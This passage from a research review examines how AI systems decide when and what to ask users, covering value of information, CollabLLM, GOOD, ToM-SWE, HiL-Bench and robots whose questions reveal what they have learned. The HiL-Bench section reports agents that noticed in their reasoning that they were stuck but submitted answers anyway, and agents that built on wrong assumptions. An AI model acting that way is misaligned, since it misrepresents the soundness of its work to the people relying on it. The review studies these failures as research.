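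Bıyık and colleagues contrast this with a popular method called volume removal, which selects questions to eliminate as many possibilities as it can. They give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would in theory rule out half of the speeds, but nobody can tell the two apart. The researchers proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal, whereas it gets the lowest under information gain.

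The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people in simulations and 12 people with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every setting (p < .005). In two of the simulations, the researchers also compared the behaviour that the robot had learned with each method, and people preferred what it had learned from the information-gain questions (p < .05).

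These questions were about preferences, and the method relied on a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong about someone, the robot may classify a hard question as easy.

How accurately people answer also depends on the question's format. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 people answered questions from software designed to work out which program they wanted. Some questions asked what the program should produce from a given input, while others offered a few options described in words. People answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately and slightly faster.

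But a question with only a few possible answers can still be hard. *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) tested 40 people on the separate tasks involved in answering a complicated question. They were 97.3% accurate at combining partial answers into a final one, but only 67.9% accurate at saying whether a question was simple or complex, even though they had seen several examples of each.

That drop matters more than it may seem. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a yes-or-no answer that was right 67.9% of the time would provide about 0.1 bits of information, roughly a third as much as one that was right 80% of the time. Developers of software that questions Sam should therefore test its questions on people first, rather than assume that yes-or-no questions are the easiest.

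### When information is worth nothing

Information gain has a blind spot: it counts every bit equally, whether or not the AI can use it. Value of information, an idea from decision theory, measures how much the answer is expected to improve what the AI does next. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for AI assistants in three steps:

1. Find the best action given what the AI believes now, and its expected result: *V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(*m*) *U*(*m*, *a*), where *U*(*m*, *a*) is how good action *a* is if *m* is true.
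2. For each possible answer, update the probabilities and find the best action again. Average the results, giving more weight to likelier answers: Σ P(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ).
3. Subtract the first result from the second.

The assistant then subtracts the cost of asking. If no question has a positive value after that, it stops asking and acts.

Suppose the software must decide whether to warn Sam about the arm rule before a shift. If Sam does not know the rule and gets no warning, the expected loss is 10. A warning always prevents that loss, but it takes time, which is itself a loss whether or not Sam needs the warning. The software starts with a 50% probability that Sam knows the rule, and Sam's answers are right 80% of the time.

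The expected loss from saying nothing is 5 before the software asks. It rises to 8 if the answer suggests that Sam lacks the rule and falls to 2 if the answer suggests that Sam has it. The table shows what the question is worth for different losses from warning.

| Cost of a warning | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Value of the question | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
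| 1 | 1 (warn) | 1 | 0 | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 3 (warn) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 5 (either) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.28 bits |
| 7 | 5 (say nothing) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 bits |
| 9 | 5 (say nothing) | 5 | 0 | 0.28 bits |

If a warning has a loss of 1, the software should warn Sam whatever the answer, because not warning Sam has an expected loss of 2 even after the more reassuring answer. The question is therefore worth nothing. If a warning has a loss of 3, the software should warn Sam only after an answer that suggests Sam lacks the rule. The expected loss is then 3 half of the time and 2 the other half. That averages 2.5, compared with 3 for always warning Sam, so the question is worth 0.5. The information gain is the same in every row.

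More reliable answers would make more questions worth asking. If Sam's answers were always right, the software could skip the warning whenever Sam knew the rule. The question would then be worth 0.5, even if the penalty for giving a warning were only 1.

Two questions can also be worth asking when one alone is not. When giving a warning carries a loss of 1, two independent answers that both suggest Sam knows the rule bring the expected loss from saying nothing down to about 0.59, so the software can skip the warning. Being able to ask twice is worth 0.14 in total. But an AI that considers only one question at a time would assign no value to the first and never ask the second. If half of Sam's errors came from a lasting misunderstanding, as in the earlier example, even two questions would be worth nothing.

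Planning problems show the same difference between learning a fact and being able to use it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 43 tasks in which an AI has to make a plan but a person holds some of the facts. In one, a factory blends sweets, and the prices of two ingredients, glucose syrup and maltose, have changed. Both changes reduce the best possible profit, but only the new maltose price changes which blend is best. Asking about the price of glucose syrup therefore cannot improve the plan.

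The researchers scored each missing fact by its regret, the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the AI didn't know whether the fact was true. Unlike value of information, this score doesn't require probabilities, because it uses only the worse of the two cases. They also paired many important facts with a "twin" that sounds just as important but has a regret of zero. In a transport task, for example, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline matters, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't change the best plan.

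A fact's regret can also depend on what else the AI knows. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself but matters once the AI knows the other facts. An AI that judged each fact separately might dismiss it.

The 2020 method makes none of these distinctions and asks about every uncertain rule. Grover's dissertation suggests that future work could use value of information to choose questions. For instance, if Squeaky's software always tucked the arm before a move, it would not need to ask whether Sam knew the arm rule.

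### Does value of information work better in practice?

Some recent language-model systems still score questions by information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to ask a follow-up question when an assistant's tool call fails for lack of information. It scores each question by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. The two measures may often agree here, because the assistant can't complete the task without the missing detail.

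*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing questions by value of information with choosing them by information gain. The assistant answered ambiguous questions and could ask what the user meant. Both versions used the same language model and the same method of tracking what the user might mean. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the information-gain version gave slightly more correct answers. But that version, and a third that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as the value-of-information version.

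In a second test, an assistant planned household cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without any examples to learn from, the value-of-information method satisfied about half of these preferences. An assistant that always asked satisfied slightly more, but it asked about eleven times as many questions.

Dong and colleagues varied the reward for a correct answer. In one game, the AI earned 1 point for identifying an animal. In another, it earned 10 for diagnosing an illness. With a fixed confidence threshold, an AI that was 90% sure would make the same choice between guessing and asking another question in both games, although a wrong guess would forfeit ten times as many points in the second. Using value of information matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered four kinds of task and different penalties per question.

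These two studies used only simulated users, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods cope with people's mistakes. The assistants also had to use a language model to estimate probabilities and results, and a poor estimate could make a useless question look valuable.

### What does it cost to interrupt someone?

To decide whether a question is worth asking, the AI needs to express the question's burden and benefit in the same units. Dong and colleagues represented the burden as a fixed penalty for each question and tested several values. In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based the penalty on message length. It was zero up to a certain number of words, then rose steadily to 1 at twice that number. Neither team measured how much a question burdened a real person.

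The time people take to answer is easier to measure, and it varies widely. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, the average ranged from 9 seconds for combining partial answers to 139 seconds for finding a single fact. *Beyond Labels: Information-Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Learning using Ranking and Selection Queries* (2026) measured how long people took to answer different kinds of question about the sentiment of words, then had software choose questions by weighing information against time. This cut the total time by more than half compared with asking only for labels.

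The time a person spends answering a question doesn't include the effort of returning to an interrupted task. In the burger-kitchen experiment, teams scored lower when they could exchange messages, which suggests that this effort can matter when people are busy. Asking questions before a shift would avoid much of it.

Acting first and letting the person correct the result can also be less inconvenient than asking. Suppose Sam asks for "the box by the door" and there are two. If Squeaky asks which one, Sam has to reply. If Squeaky picks one at random, Sam has to reply only half the time, but a wrong choice also wastes a trip. If *c* is the inconvenience of a reply and *w* is the inconvenience of a wasted trip, the total is *c* for asking and (*c* + *w*)/2 on average for guessing. Squeaky should ask only if a wasted trip is more inconvenient than a reply.

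Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed their assistant so that users could correct its answers. When simulated users could do this, the assistant asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method in this comparison, which used a small model, had a higher combined number.

This works only if corrections contain the information the AI needs. In 79 sessions, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play a person who knew the facts the AI was missing. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user did this in 7% of replies, so tests with simulated users may make corrections look more useful than they are.

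The participants were not experts in the tasks. They worked from notes and used a tool that checked each plan. The researchers had also asked them to answer only questions about specific things, which may have discouraged them from volunteering facts. Real experts might explain more, or they might be too busy to explain as much.

None of these calculations counts what the person may learn from the question, although *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) designs questions partly for that purpose. The calculations also don't specify how bad an uncorrected mistake could be. A wrong box means another trip for Squeaky, but Sam cannot undo a fall, so software that cannot prevent a fall has a much stronger reason to ask about the arm first.

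## How well do language-model assistants learn about their users by asking?

Grover and colleagues' software starts with a list of rules that Sam might know, and works out how each candidate version of Sam would answer a question. A language model doesn't need the list. It can ask Sam what Squeaky has to do before it drives, and Sam can reply in any words, perhaps mentioning a rule that no engineer had thought of. But without candidate versions of Sam to compare, the language model can't check beforehand that a question will distinguish between two of them, or count how many remain after the answer.

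The user model also varies in form. It may be a written profile of the person or a list of weighted hypotheses. Many assistants have neither. Their language model processes the conversation again before every reply, and anything it has inferred about the person stays implicit in its network.

### Questions about preferences

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested free-form questions with 388 people. The researchers gave GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) a short description of a task and had it question each person for up to five minutes. The tasks were to recommend articles, judge when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and decide which email addresses a website should accept. The researchers called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

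GPT-4 asked one of three kinds of question: invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking; yes-or-no questions; or open-ended questions about things like hobbies. Afterwards, the person judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the transcript alone. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's real answer. If it put 80% on "yes", it scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers also measured how quickly the score rose, minute by minute.

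The main comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. On the measure that rewards speed, the questions did better in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three tasks, but with only 20 to 30 people per group, the difference on the moral task was not statistically significant. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less so.

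Questions help partly because people cannot fully describe their own preferences. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In that task, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions with participants' written paragraphs than with no information.

GATE only changed the instructions to an existing model. *STaR-GATE* (2024) went further and fine-tuned a language model to ask clarifying questions.

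### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

Common training methods discourage questions because they reward each reply by itself. A question has not yet produced anything useful, so a complete answer built on a guess tends to look better. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that it depends on how the conversation continues:

1. The model generates several possible replies at some point in a conversation.
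2. A second language model plays the user, and the conversation continues for a few turns after each reply.
3. A scoring function rates each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average rating becomes the reward for the reply that started them, and training makes the better replies more likely.

The rating has three parts:

rating = success − min(*λ* × length, 1) + engagement

Success is measured by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. Length is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the conversation, and *λ* sets the penalty for them. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A question can therefore receive a high reward if the answer improves the result enough to justify a longer conversation. This trade-off is a rough, learned counterpart to value of information.

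In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote the code at once and assumed the user also wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. The trained model first asked which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. The code scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher under a reward that took the next two or three turns into account.

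Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing the user. The table compares one trained version with the original and with a version whose instructions encouraged it to ask questions. The document score measures overlap with a target article.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Document score | Programs that passed | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
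| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The gains are consistent but small in absolute terms, and the model was weak to begin with.

A further test used questions that earlier researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. It also asked about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% and 4%. The signal-detection measure *d*′ describes how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, however readily they respond, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. From these rates, *d*′ is about 0.66 for the trained model, 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for the original. Training therefore roughly doubled the small model's ability to recognise ambiguity, bringing it level with GPT-4o. The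 trained model asks much more often than GPT-4o because it is readier to ask, not because it is better at recognising ambiguity.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three versions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They finished 15.6% sooner than with the version that had only been told to ask, which implies that this version took about 6% longer than the original. One participant complained that the version told to ask kept repeating the same questions. The trained model had a milder form of this problem, with one person reporting that they had to repeat information.

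### Listing and ranking possible goals

Unlike CollabLLM, *Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue* (GOOD) keeps an explicit list of what the user seems to want and revises it as the person talks. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then add that it must contain no dairy.

The first version, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), used Bayes' rule much as the software did with Sam's missing tuck. The likelihood came from a language model that played a person with each possible goal, which gave an estimate of how probable the real dialogue would be if the person had that goal. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a later version that ranks goals by comparing them in pairs:

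1. After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the person has only implied.
2. It removes sets that no longer fit.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs and decides which is more likely, given the dialogue. The more likely set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. Ties count for less.
4. The software works out each set's share of winning points. Sets with a high share and low variance guide the next action, and the assistant can ask about the others.

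A set of goals with 5 winning points and 2 losing points has a share of 5/7, or 71%. This is its success rate in comparisons, not the probability that the person has those goals. The variance comes from a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate, and it falls as comparisons accumulate. With 10 and 4 points, the share is the same but the variance is about half as large. Running more comparisons could therefore reduce the software's uncertainty even if the person had said nothing new.

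Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When the list contained reworded versions of every option, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time, while asking GPT-5.4-mini directly for the most likely goal gave the right answer only 59% of the time. When a language model generated the list instead, pairwise comparison found the right answer 33% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4-mini did when it answered without a list (37%).

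Grover and colleagues' method has the same problem when a rule is missing from its list of candidates, but a language model can add rules to its list during the conversation.

Ma and colleagues also ran full conversations about grocery shopping, household robots and programming. In every setting, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat a model that simply had the whole conversation, at a slightly higher cost per round. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but that lead was built into the scoring rules, which penalised any system that showed no explicit goals. Language models played the users and did the scoring. In a small check, people's ratings correlated strongly with the automatic ones (0.99 for a sample of shopping results and 0.85 for the robot), but those people were rating the results against somebody else's profile. Ma and colleagues did not test whether GOOD could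 infer a real person's goals.

### A written profile that carries over

Unlike a colleague, GOOD starts afresh with each conversation. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent dedicated to keeping notes on the developer. The notes include complete records of past sessions, a summary of each session's aims and preferences, and an overall profile. When an instruction is vague, the coding agent consults the second agent, which searches the notes and suggests what the developer probably wants.

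The researchers built a benchmark of 500 programming tasks with vague instructions. GPT-5 simulated the developers, using 15 profiles drawn from 453 real sessions. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, solved 59.7% of the tasks with the partner and 18.1% without it. Memory is especially useful in this benchmark because past sessions contain preferences that the instructions leave out, and some simulated developers answer only one question or refuse to answer too many. In an older benchmark without past sessions, the difference was smaller, 63.4% against 51.9%.

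Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions fully or in part. The study had no comparison version, so it doesn't show how much the acceptance rate depended on the profile. Some suggestions, such as adding a test for a new function or keeping edits small, would suit many developers.

### Training on simulated mental states

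Real conversations rarely come with a record of what the user was thinking, which makes it hard to train a model to respond to those thoughts. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) uses simulated users instead. At each turn, a simulator updates a record of an imaginary user's goals, concerns, mood and trust in the assistant, then writes the user's next message from that record. A second model, the Oracle, uses both the record and the message to write a reply. The researchers then train an ordinary model, the student, to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone.

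The training set had 8,244 examples, of which 3,312 were dialogues and the rest were questions about the simulated users. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for comparison.

| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies that follow a user's preferences (PrefEval) | 23.4% | 56.8% | 90.8% |
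| Choosing the reply that suits a user (PersonaMem-v2) | 32.0% | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Predicting a story character's belief (BigToM) | 31.0% | 44.0% | 93.5% |
| Predicting a story character's action (BigToM) | 23.5% | 31.0% | 88.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B also improved on all four. A third model, OLMo-3-7B, got 26.6 percentage points better at following preferences but 8.2 points worse at predicting beliefs and 7.0 points worse at predicting actions. So an assistant can get better at tailoring its replies while getting worse at predicting what someone believes.

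The method has a limitation that matters for asking questions. Let *x* be the conversation, *s* the hidden mental state and *y* the reply. The best the student can do is to match the Oracle's replies averaged over the states that fit the conversation:

student's target = Σ P(*s* | *x*) × P(Oracle replies *y* | *x*, *s*)

Suppose 60% of simulated users who order Squeaky to room B do not know the arm rule, and the Oracle explains it to them. The other 40% know the rule, and the Oracle carries out their order. If conversations with the two groups look the same, a student that imitates the Oracle perfectly will explain the rule 60% of the time, at random. The student would do better to ask whether the user knows the rule, but the Oracle already has that information and so has little reason to demonstrate asking.

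No real users took part in the evaluation. Human annotators checked 1,240 of the generated conversations and judged 98% of them coherent and consistent with the simulated person. This check did not measure how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues leave drawing out real users' intentions for future work.

### Do current models know when to ask?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether an AI agent notices that it lacks information in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed three to five necessary facts from each or made them unclear. A database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining quick, or request figures for northern California but name schools in the south. The agent can ask about these gaps, but most become apparent only after it starts work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6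 found 61% of the missing facts, but only 11% when it had to base its questions on the task description alone.

The benchmark also measures how well an agent asks questions. Recall is the share of missing facts it asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a missing fact. The score, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four out of five missing facts by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

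The results from April 2026 were poor. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
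| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and built on wrong assumptions, whereas Claude often noticed. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Models have improved a great deal since then. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33. The score is unlabelled but is probably the solution rate, because the figures for the two older GPT models are close to their solution rates in April and far from their Ask-F1 scores. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score well above their April results, so it is safer to compare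 models within the ranking than with the table.

If the figures are solution rates, the top-ranked models now do about as well when they have to ask for missing facts as the April models did when given every fact. Very few tasks can be solved without asking, so these models must be identifying most of what is missing. The ranking does not show how many needless questions they ask.

Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of facts found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training only on software tasks improved its questions about databases, although each test used only 30 tasks.

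The evidence on deployed agents comes from developers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

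When the agent stopped by itself, it most often offered a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In 13% of stops it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it asked for passwords or other access. Claude itself classified the reasons. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures show that a widely used agent asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder, but they don't measure whether it asked when it should have.

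Frequent asking can also be a sign of weakness. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze game in which a model could move its own character or give the move to a human partner, whose character was sometimes closer to the target. GPT-5.6 Sol involved the human in 82.5% of its first moves when the human was closer, and never when the human was not. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the human about equally often wherever the two characters stood. Four of the researchers played the human role, so the study is better evidence about the models than about people.

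### When the user is also a language model

Most of these scores depend on simulated users. In HiL-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B plays the human expert. If a question matches a missing fact, the model returns the exact answer. Otherwise, it returns a fixed message that the question is irrelevant. This makes the test repeatable, but it leaves out the ways real experts can misremember, misunderstand or get tired of questions. In Tang and colleagues' study, people correcting an AI's plan were much less helpful than a simulated user.

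Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured what this does to training. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

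The researchers then had 283 people do writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. In each of at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-player.

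Testing with the role-player would have hidden this difference. The table shows the scores out of 100 that language-model judges gave each assistant with each kind of simulated user.

| Assistant | With the role-player | With the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Both trained assistants look equally good with the role-player, and far better than the untrained one. The role-player is cooperative and predictable, so an assistant can learn to do well with it without learning to handle people who withhold information or express themselves ambiguously. A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

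The result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which was also trained with a role-player but left its users more satisfied. Several differences between the studies could explain this. CollabLLM started from a larger assistant, rewarded engagement directly, and told its role-player to copy the style of earlier messages. Suh and colleagues also found that more realistic role-players, which began with a real user's message or had traits such as impatience, trained better assistants on an automatic benchmark. But they tested only assistants trained with the simplest kind of role-player with people. Role-players may still be useful for training, but an assistant's high score with one is weak evidence that it benefits people.

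How well a simulated user imitates a person also depends on the subject. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on questions about the ethics of stealing bread. Nobody has made the same comparison for false beliefs about how a machine works. A language model trained on how robots behave may not make Sam's mistakes consistently, or may make them only when its instructions describe them explicitly.

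### A missing detail or a model of the person?

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent can complete a request. Each missing fact has one correct value, no matter who supplies it, so an agent could find every one without learning anything about the person who answered. Most of Claude Code's reasons for stopping are similar, such as needing a decision, a test result or a password. CollabLLM's questions are more personal because they concern what the particular user wants, but the reward depends on the finished document or program and does not increase when the model learns something that would help with the next one.

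GATE and ToM-SWE come closer to building a lasting model of the user. GATE has to predict judgements about cases that never came up in the conversation, so collecting isolated details is not enough. ToM-SWE's profile persists from one session to the next, though much of its content comes from records of past work and relatively little from asking. Both describe what people like and how they prefer to work, but not how people think a task works, which Grover and colleagues set out to learn with their questions.

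Mind2Dialogue's simulator keeps a record of a user's concerns and judgements, but the student doesn't see it. The belief tests are about characters in stories. GOOD's experiments covered only goals, though it could in principle list beliefs too, since "Sam thinks the arm can stay out" is as easy to write as "Sam wants the box in room B".

Suppose Sam tells an assistant of this kind to have Squeaky take a large box to room B. The assistant might well notice that there are two large boxes and ask which one Sam means. Sam's answer would settle which box to move, but the assistant would not learn from it that Sam thinks Squeaky can drive with a large box in its arm.

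## Do an AI's questions show people what it has learned?

Sam can also learn from the assistant's questions. When it asks which of the two large boxes to move, it evidently doesn't know which one Sam means. Over a series of questions, Sam might learn what the assistant has and hasn't worked out. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) made this argument for active learning, in which a system chooses its own questions. They called active learning "inherently transparent" because each question shows something the system is unsure about.

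But the question about the boxes could also mislead Sam, because it suggests that Squeaky can move either box, which is what Sam wrongly believes. And if the software asks whether Squeaky could drive with its arm out, Sam can't tell whether the question is meant to find out about the robot or about Sam. Grover and colleagues' software might already have the arm rule and ask only to find out whether Sam knows it.

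### A question that makes the robot look confused

Habibian and colleagues found a problem even when it is clear what the questions are about. In their example, a robot arm is learning how a person wants the dishes put away. The person wants them carried close to the table, in case they fall, and stacked. From earlier answers, the robot is confident about where to stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them. It shows the person two ways of doing the job and asks which is better.

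The table shows three questions it could ask.

| Question | First option | Second option | What the robot learns about height | What the person infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | Stays low and stacks the dishes | Stays high and does not stack them | A lot | The robot is unsure about height and stacking |
| Most revealing | Starts low, goes high, stacks | Starts high, goes low, stacks | Nothing, because the average height is the same | The robot is unsure only about height |
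| Combined | Stays low and stacks | Starts high, then comes down to stack | A useful amount | The robot is unsure only about height |

The first question has the highest information gain because its options differ most in height. But an arm that never comes down can't stack the dishes, so the options also differ in something the robot has already learned. Anyone watching would reasonably think the robot had not understood where the dishes go.

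### How the robot predicts what a question will reveal

To avoid such questions, the robot needs to estimate what the person thinks it has learned. In the notation of human-aware planning, this is part of Mᴿₕ, the person's model of the robot.

The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the person's possible preferences. Nobody could guess the whole distribution from a few questions, so Habibian and colleagues use a summary, *z*\*. The robot works out the best path for each set of preferences it considers possible, then takes the average and standard deviation of each feature, such as height, across those paths. The averages describe what the robot would do if it started now, and the standard deviations show where it is unsure. In the dishes example, distance from the stack might have an average and standard deviation of 0, while height has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation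 of 0.3.

The person cannot see *z*\* but can update a belief about it, *b*ₕ, after each question:

*b*ₕ(*z*) ∝ P(*z*) × ∏ P(*Q* | *z*), where P(*Q* | *z*) ∝ exp(−‖(*μ*, *σ*) − *z*‖²)

- *z* is one possible summary of what the robot has learned.
- P(*z*) is how likely the person thought that summary was at the start.
- *Q* is a question, and ∏ multiplies the values for the last few questions, which are the ones the person is assumed to remember.
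- *μ* and *σ* are the averages and standard deviations of the features across the options in the question.

This formula assumes that people expect the options to resemble what the robot has learned. If both options stack the dishes but differ in height, it would seem to people that the robot has learned to stack but is still uncertain about height.

Suppose the person is equally inclined to believe that the robot is unsure only about height, which is true, or about both features. If the robot were unsure about both, the distance from the stack might have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5. Now the robot asks the most informative question, with distances of 0 and 1 and heights of 0.2 and 0.8. By the formula, the false possibility becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the true one. After three such questions, it is about 4.5 times as likely. With the combined question, where both distances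 are 0 and the average heights are 0.2 and 0.6, the ratios are the same but favour the truth. (All these figures are for illustration.)

The robot then chooses the question with the highest total score:

score = information gain + *λ* × *b*ₕ(*z*\*)

The second term is higher when the person is likely to end up with the right idea of what the robot has learned. The designer sets *λ*, which determines how much this term counts. When *λ* is 0, the robot considers only information gain, and when *λ* is very large, it considers almost nothing but revealing what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with *λ* = 1.

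With a fixed *λ*, the robot's questions gradually become more revealing. Each answer leaves the robot with less to find out, so the information gain from further questions falls towards zero. The revealing term doesn't shrink this way, so it eventually determines which question the robot asks. Habibian and colleagues proved this assuming that the person's preferences stay the same and that the person always answers accordingly.

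A robot that has learned everything could go on asking questions, which would take the person's time without giving the robot any new information. It might then be quicker for the robot to say what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues mention speech and augmented reality as other ways to communicate this, but do not compare them with questions.

Software can sometimes show what it has learned without asking a less informative question. Suppose Squeaky's software has learned that Sam knows the crouch rule and now needs to find out whether Sam knows the arm rule. It could start with the torso down and the arm out, and ask whether "move" would work. Or it could start with the torso up instead and ask whether "crouch, move" would work. Sam's answer to either question would be equally informative, but the second question also shows that the software expects a crouch before a move. The questions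 in Grover and colleagues' 2020 method cannot reflect earlier answers this way if the software prepares them all before the person arrives.

### What people inferred from a robot's questions

Habibian and colleagues first checked whether people read questions as the formula predicts. They showed 50 people videos of a robot arm asking questions about three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. In some videos the robot was unsure only about height, and in others about both height and the ball. The questions were chosen to reveal as much as possible about what the robot had learned. After each set of three, people rated how well the robot understood each preference, and they correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences it was unsure about (p < .001).

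That survey did not include questions chosen for information gain, but a simulation did. Each of its 100 simulated users answered 20 questions. When questions were chosen only for information gain, users found out no more about what the robot had learned than they did from random questions. When questions were chosen only to be revealing, the robot learned about as slowly as it did from random ones. With the combined method, the robot learned as fast as it did with questions chosen only for information gain, and users were as well informed as they were with questions chosen only to be revealing. The simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the result shows that the two aims are compatible if the formula is right, but the simulation did not test whether the formula describes people.

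In the first study with a physical robot, ten people taught a Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark targets and sort objects. They did each task twice, with eight questions each time. The robot considered only information gain in one round and used the combined method in the other, and participants didn't know which method it was using. The table compares their ratings.

| What people rated | Result for the combined method | Test |
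|---|---|---|
| How easy the questions were | Easier | F(1,78) = 11.12, p < .01 |
| Whether the questions revealed what the robot had learned | More revealing | p < .01 |
| Whether the questions focused on specific parts of the task | More focused | p < .01 |
| Whether the final behaviour matched their preferences | No significant difference | F(1,78) = 1.44, p = .233 |

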